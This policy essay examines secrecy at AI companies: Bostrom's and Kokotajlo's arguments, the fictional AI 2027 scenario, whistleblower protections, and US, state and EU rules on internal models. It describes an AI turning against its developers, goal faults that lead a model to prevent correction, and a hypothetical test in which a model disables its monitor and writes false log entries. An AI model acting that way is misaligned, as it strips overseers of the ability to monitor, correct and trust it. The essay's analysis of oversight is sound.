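### What a project hides, and from whom

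An AI project may keep secrets from rivals (including foreign governments and thieves), the public, overseers such as directors and regulators, and its own staff. These secrets may include its model's weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

| What the project hides | A good reason for hiding it | Whom the reason covers | Whom it doesn't cover |
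|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief could run the model without safeguards | Rivals, the public, most staff | Overseers, who can test the model on the company's machines |
| Training methods | Competitors could catch up | Rivals, and so the public | Overseers who promise confidentiality |
| Capabilities | News of a breakthrough may spur competitors on | Rivals, perhaps the public | Overseers, and staff who work with the model |
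| Safety failures | Details may help an attacker | The public, until there is a fix | Overseers and staff |
| Intended uses | A military customer's plans may be sensitive | Rivals and the public | Overseers, and staff who are building the product |

Anything a company tells the public also reaches its rivals, but it can inform a regulator or its own engineers without informing rivals, unless somebody leaks. The usual reasons for secrecy are therefore weakest when applied to overseers. Leaders of secret projects sometimes withhold information from overseers anyway. Those running the Manhattan Project kept most of Congress uninformed about the bomb while Soviet spies were passing details of it to Moscow.

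### The case for secrecy

*AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes in detail how Chinese agents steal the weights of a model called Agent-2 from OpenBrain, a fictional American company. They use an insider's administrator credentials to take about 4 per cent of the weights from each of roughly 25 servers, and they finish in less than two hours. Each additional person with such credentials is someone else a spy could bribe or trick, and nobody can take back stolen weights.

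Misuse is a related danger. A company can make its model refuse dangerous requests, but this safeguard holds only while the model stays on the company's servers, because someone who holds the weights can retrain it to comply. Later in the scenario, outside evaluators retrain a cheaper OpenBrain model on public data about biological weapons, and it proves alarmingly good at instructing amateurs.

The effect of secrecy on competition is harder to judge. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines what would happen if developers promptly published their code and scientific ideas, including the long-term effects on two problems. The control problem is how to make a very capable AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to ensure that the people who control it use it for the common good.

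If everybody had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them would be close to the leader. Bostrom thought this would make it hard for the leader to pause. In his example, the developer needs six more months to build and test a control mechanism after the rest of the AI works. A company with a nine-month lead could finish this work and still be three months ahead, but if openness had cut its lead to two months, it would end up four months behind. A leader in a close race would also struggle to accept a safety mechanism that made its AI slower or less capable.

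Bostrom adds that the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be willing to go ahead without safeguards. If each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent with three developers and 65 per cent with ten.

He also found that openness could make AI safer. Developers get much more objective feedback about their AI's abilities than about its safety, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders could correct this bias, and they might care more about safety because they don't profit from the product. He notes, however, that an unusually altruistic developer might be more conscientious than the outsiders. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.

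His verdict therefore depended on what a developer revealed. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good as long as it didn't give away too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. Openness about capabilities had mixed effects, because it would help society prepare but might intensify the race. Publishing code early on might do little harm, since the information would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. A developer could start open and close later, but a policy it can reverse is not a firm commitment to share the benefits.

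Bostrom called all of this tentative, and he was writing when the leading companies still published much of their research. His worry about racing applies mainly to sharing code and science. It is a weak reason to hide a failed safety test, and no reason to hide one from an overseer who will keep the details private.

### Kokotajlo's argument against training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo argued against secrecy in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. His first premise is that there is a good chance somebody will train one before 2030.

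He then argued that the developer would keep it secret for some months by default. He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before telling the public. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown. One reader doubted that such a project could be very secret, since anybody could guess what a company nine months ahead was ahead on. That may be true, but a regulator can't do much with a guess. Secrecy is also difficult because data centres are hard to hide and investors want to hear about progress. But an AI that does most of the research replaces many of the employees who might have talked.

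If the project is secret, a few dozen people will have to find out whether the AI is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials will decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects even a power-hungry company to tell the president about the project, because a president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would consider the whistleblower a traitor. The president would lack the expertise to check the company's claims and would hesitate to consult many experts because each might leak.

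Kokotajlo thinks a group this small will probably make a fatal mistake. Some faults in an AI's goals would lead it to stop people from noticing and correcting those faults. Even one such fault could be catastrophic if the AI is more capable than its developers and has access to everything. He thinks the most likely outcome is that the people in charge will believe their AI is safe when it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended.

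That prediction goes well beyond the evidence. The rough percentages he gives for different outcomes add up to 95 and include two types he never defines, so they don't help much. But his case against secrecy needs only the more modest claim that a wider group would catch more errors. Suppose each reviewer has a 2 per cent chance of spotting a particular flaw, independently of the others. Thirty reviewers would then have a 45 per cent chance of finding it, and 300 would be almost certain to. Colleagues who run the same tests and share the same assumptions aren't independent, so hiring 270 more of them would help much less than this calculation suggests, and outsiders with different methods would add more.

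His last premise concerns an AI that works as intended. Those who control it could tell it to help them take over the government. They might also be tempted to do something less extreme. For instance, they might fear being prosecuted for reckless decisions they had made along the way if they gave up power, and ask the AI how to avoid prosecution.

Kokotajlo used to favor secrecy because he thought that openness would cause a race, and that the best protection was for good people to build powerful AI first. By 2025 he had concluded that rivals were racing about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. He had also come to think that good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. His earlier view had wrongly assumed that the only alternative to secrecy was publishing the model weights.

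He now favours a compromise in which the public would learn what the latest systems can do and outside scientists could study them, but the weights would be kept away from terrorists. Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once a company's model passed certain benchmarks, the company would publish its best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it thinks it isn't endangering the public, which its employees could criticise online without asking permission. He is less sure of these proposals than of the argument for them.

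### How the secret comes out in *AI 2027*

In the fictional scenario AI 2027, the company OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release its model Agent-2. Only the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies know what it can do. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 solely for its own research, so the British know nothing about it. Under new security rules, the company then pushes out some employees who care about AI safety because it fears they might blow the whistle.

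By September, researchers at OpenBrain suspect that a later model, Agent-4, is working against them, and they circulate a memo. The safety team wants to stop using the model, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In October somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, allied governments are furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government representatives. The committee hears the case for stopping, as well as objections from executives who fear losing the lead. The chief executive proposes more monitoring and training so that work can continue at almost full speed.

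This is fiction, so it can't show that a leak is likely or that a committee would hesitate. Its most useful detail is the definition of deployment, because negotiators can check real agreements for the same loophole.

### Rivals who learn and outsiders who can't act

Readers raised serious objections in the discussion below *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. One pointed out that American companies don't spy on one another as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so competitors might learn a great deal from Kokotajlo's measures. Published results would show them which research was worth pursuing and help them raise money, and access to the model would let them train cheaper models on its answers.

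Another reader replied that the comparison should be with a rule that binds every company. The question is whether companies spend more on safety when their American rivals are further behind, and whether that outweighs the benefit of informing everybody else. He suspected that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is happening already. The wider public can dismiss the same news as hype until a credible source confirms it. The critic was sympathetic, but still estimated a 2 to 20 per cent chance that public pressure would make safety spending worse.

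Nobody has measured how much such disclosures would speed up a rival, and the effect surely depends on what the company discloses. Giving 10,000 researchers access reveals more than publishing a list of benchmark scores, and a safety case could leave out the training methods. Kokotajlo says that project leaders will tend to exaggerate the harm.

The other objection is that informing people doesn't give them power. A reader argued that whoever chooses the goals of a superhuman AI will control the future, even if everyone else is watching. If the developers tell the president, he may take over the project. If they go public and try to hold a global vote, the government may subvert it, and nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity. On this view, disclosure only affects which small group ends up in charge.

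Kokotajlo concedes part of this, since he expects the same few people to make the decisions under his proposals. He hopes that they would hear a wider range of views first, and that an informed public would be harder to overpower. That is a real benefit, but it falls short of accountability because outsiders still couldn't impose consequences. Even people with both knowledge and power may not use them, as the city council at Nauvoo showed.

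### Remedies inside the company

The simplest way to inform more people is to open safety assessments to all staff. Instead of 30 people, perhaps 2,000 would know which tests a model had failed and why the company was still using it. They could object, refuse to work on it or resign together, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how much pressure a united staff can put on a board. An assessment can describe a failure without giving the training method, so a leak would usually embarrass the company without ending its lead over competitors. But employees may not want to act. Many own shares that lose value if a product is late, and someone who has just read a worrying assessment may assume that a colleague with more expertise is dealing with it.

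Whistleblower protection lets insiders take information further, to a regulator, a legislator or the press. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary law offers little help because it protects people who report violations of the law, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal yet. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024.

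Retaliation is also hard to prove. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right. A law can help by requiring the employer to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

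Even perfect whistleblower protection wouldn't help if employees didn't know what was being concealed. Compartmentalisation and automation both reduce the number of potential whistleblowers. A whistleblower also needs documents, because people have heard many exaggerated claims about AI and may dismiss an unsupported warning as another one.

### Remedies that bring in outsiders

An overseer with full access can inspect internal models, test results and logs without asking permission each time. A committee of directors could dismiss the chief executive over what it found, and a government institute could order the company to stop if the law gave it that power. Access does little for an overseer who can't interpret the results, or who accepts the chief executive's explanation of them, as the Theranos directors did. Access should also cover every model the company uses, including those it never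 releases.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company alongside its staff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this arrangement in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could see a test go wrong on the day it happened and ask the testers about it in person. They usually can't stop anything themselves, so it matters a great deal whom they may tell. An evaluator who needs the company's consent to publish, or whom the company can remove, is in much the same position as an employee. Evaluators may also begin to think like employees after working with them for a few months.

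Auditors work less closely with a company, which makes it easier for them to stay independent. They compare the company's controls with its records at intervals and report to the directors, a regulator or the public. An auditor whom the company pays and can replace may be reluctant to challenge it, and sampling can miss rare events. If one of 400 test records contains a serious failure and the auditor reads 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 5 per cent, so even a careful auditor might give the directors a reassuring report.

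Regular reports on internal deployment would show a regulator which unreleased models a company was using and for what, which is the information the British lacked in *AI 2027*. But the company writes the reports, and a quarterly one may arrive after the company has replaced the model it describes. The regulator also needs staff who can understand the reports and the authority to respond to them.

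Deadlines for reporting incidents get information to a regulator faster, within hours or days. The time limit normally starts when the company notices the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can meet every deadline and still report an incident long after it happened. The definition of an incident matters just as much, because a company has no duty to report a near miss if the law counts only actual harm.

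Unlike the other remedies, a time limit on secrecy eventually gives everybody the information. A company might have to publish each concealed safety failure after six months unless somebody outside the inner circle agreed to extend the period. Leaders who know that the public will read about their decisions have a reason to make decisions they can defend. Announcing the rule in advance should also reduce the damage to trust when the secret comes out, as it did in the formal model. However, the limit has no effect if the outsider approves every extension, and some information, such as a recipe for a weapon, should stay secret permanently. Six months is also a long time in AI development, so people may learn of a decision too late to change it.

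### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than most measures in covering models that a company uses internally. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also restricts lying and paltering by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but developers can still withhold a good deal of information.

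California's AI law gives special whistleblower protection only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments restricted who is eligible. An engineer on another team who finds evidence of such a risk has to rely on ordinary employment law. The law protects reports to managers and public authorities, but not to newspapers. The maximum penalty for breaking its reporting rules is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

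New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has its own frontier-model measure, SB 315. Congress might override parts of both, as well as parts of California's law. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a 269-page draft that two members of the House released in June. It cites lawyers at DLA Piper who think the draft's rules for large developers draw on the three states' laws.

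The draft Great American AI Act would make large developers report critical safety incidents to the government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* adds that the draft would require independent safety audits and protect whistleblowers. In return, it would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate activities at or after deployment. If courts decided that a model used only internally was still in development, states would lose the power to regulate the models that the public can't see. When the draft came out, its sponsors were asking for comments before introducing it as a bill.

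A separate federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says he tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and that it was still pending in early November. It would cover reports of security weaknesses and breaches of federal law. More importantly, it would cover reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, so an employee wouldn't need to show that the danger was illegal.

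The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market. An introductory passage of the Act suggests that a model used only for internal processes may be exempt if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for the next commercial model is a borderline case, because the company could call this internal research while a regulator could consider it essential to the product.

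The newest US arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it, and doesn't name the auditors or specify in detail what they must test. In October, Trump announced a task force that, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

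The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committee review compliance by the same date. These dates at least let outsiders notice if a company does nothing. But an auditor who finds a serious problem reports to the company's own directors, and the accord creates no duty to tell anyone else.

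### A failed test

Suppose a Californian company with 2,000 employees has signed the accord and uses an unreleased model to write code for its research. On 1 March 2027, three testers give the model a task and a chance to disable the program that monitors it. The model disables the program in 6 of 50 runs, and in 2 of those it also writes a false log entry. The testers tell the head of safety, who tells the chief executive.

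| Who knows | With no rules | With the law and accord as they stand | With all the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a day | Those five people | The same five | The five, two embedded evaluators, and any employee who opens the safety assessment |
| After a month | About 30 people who work on the model or guard it | The 30, and possibly the auditor and a board committee | Most staff, the board committee and the regulator |
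| After a year | The 30, and anyone they have told | Probably the auditor and the committee, and California if the company's summaries mention the test | The public too, without details that would help an attacker |

Under SB 53, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring has caused a reportable incident, unless it did so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Such a test result therefore never starts the 15-day reporting deadline. The exclusion is sensible because a duty to report every bad result would encourage companies to run easier tests. A company should still mention the result to the state if it affects its summary of internal risks. By March 2028 it may have sent four summaries, but an official would learn almost nothing from one that described the result as "testing identified areas for improvement".

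Without further rules, the chief executive can decide alone whether the model keeps working. She may have good grounds for carrying on, since the testers might have set up the monitor badly and a pause would set research back by months. With the remedies in place, she could have a week to repeat the test before the regulator's deadline began, so that a faulty setup didn't cause public alarm. If the model disabled the monitor again, the regulator would hear by the end of March and could order the company to restrict the model. The company's rivals would gain little if the news leaked, because knowing that a model can switch off a monitor doesn't show them how to build a better model.

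The remedies could still fail if the head of safety records the result as inconclusive. Every employee can read the assessment, but they won't learn from it that anything significant happened. An auditor who samples the records will probably miss the original. The two evaluators might have been in the room, or watching another team that day. If they were elsewhere, the best remaining chance is that one of the three testers reports what happened. California's law protects her if she tells the state's attorney general and has reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If she tells a friend in the sales department and he makes the report, he doesn't have the same protection.

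With a six-month expiry date, the public would hear about the test in September. By then the model could have spent the summer writing code for its successor, and the company might already have stopped using it. Readers could still ask why the company carried on, and whether anyone had tested the successor the same way.
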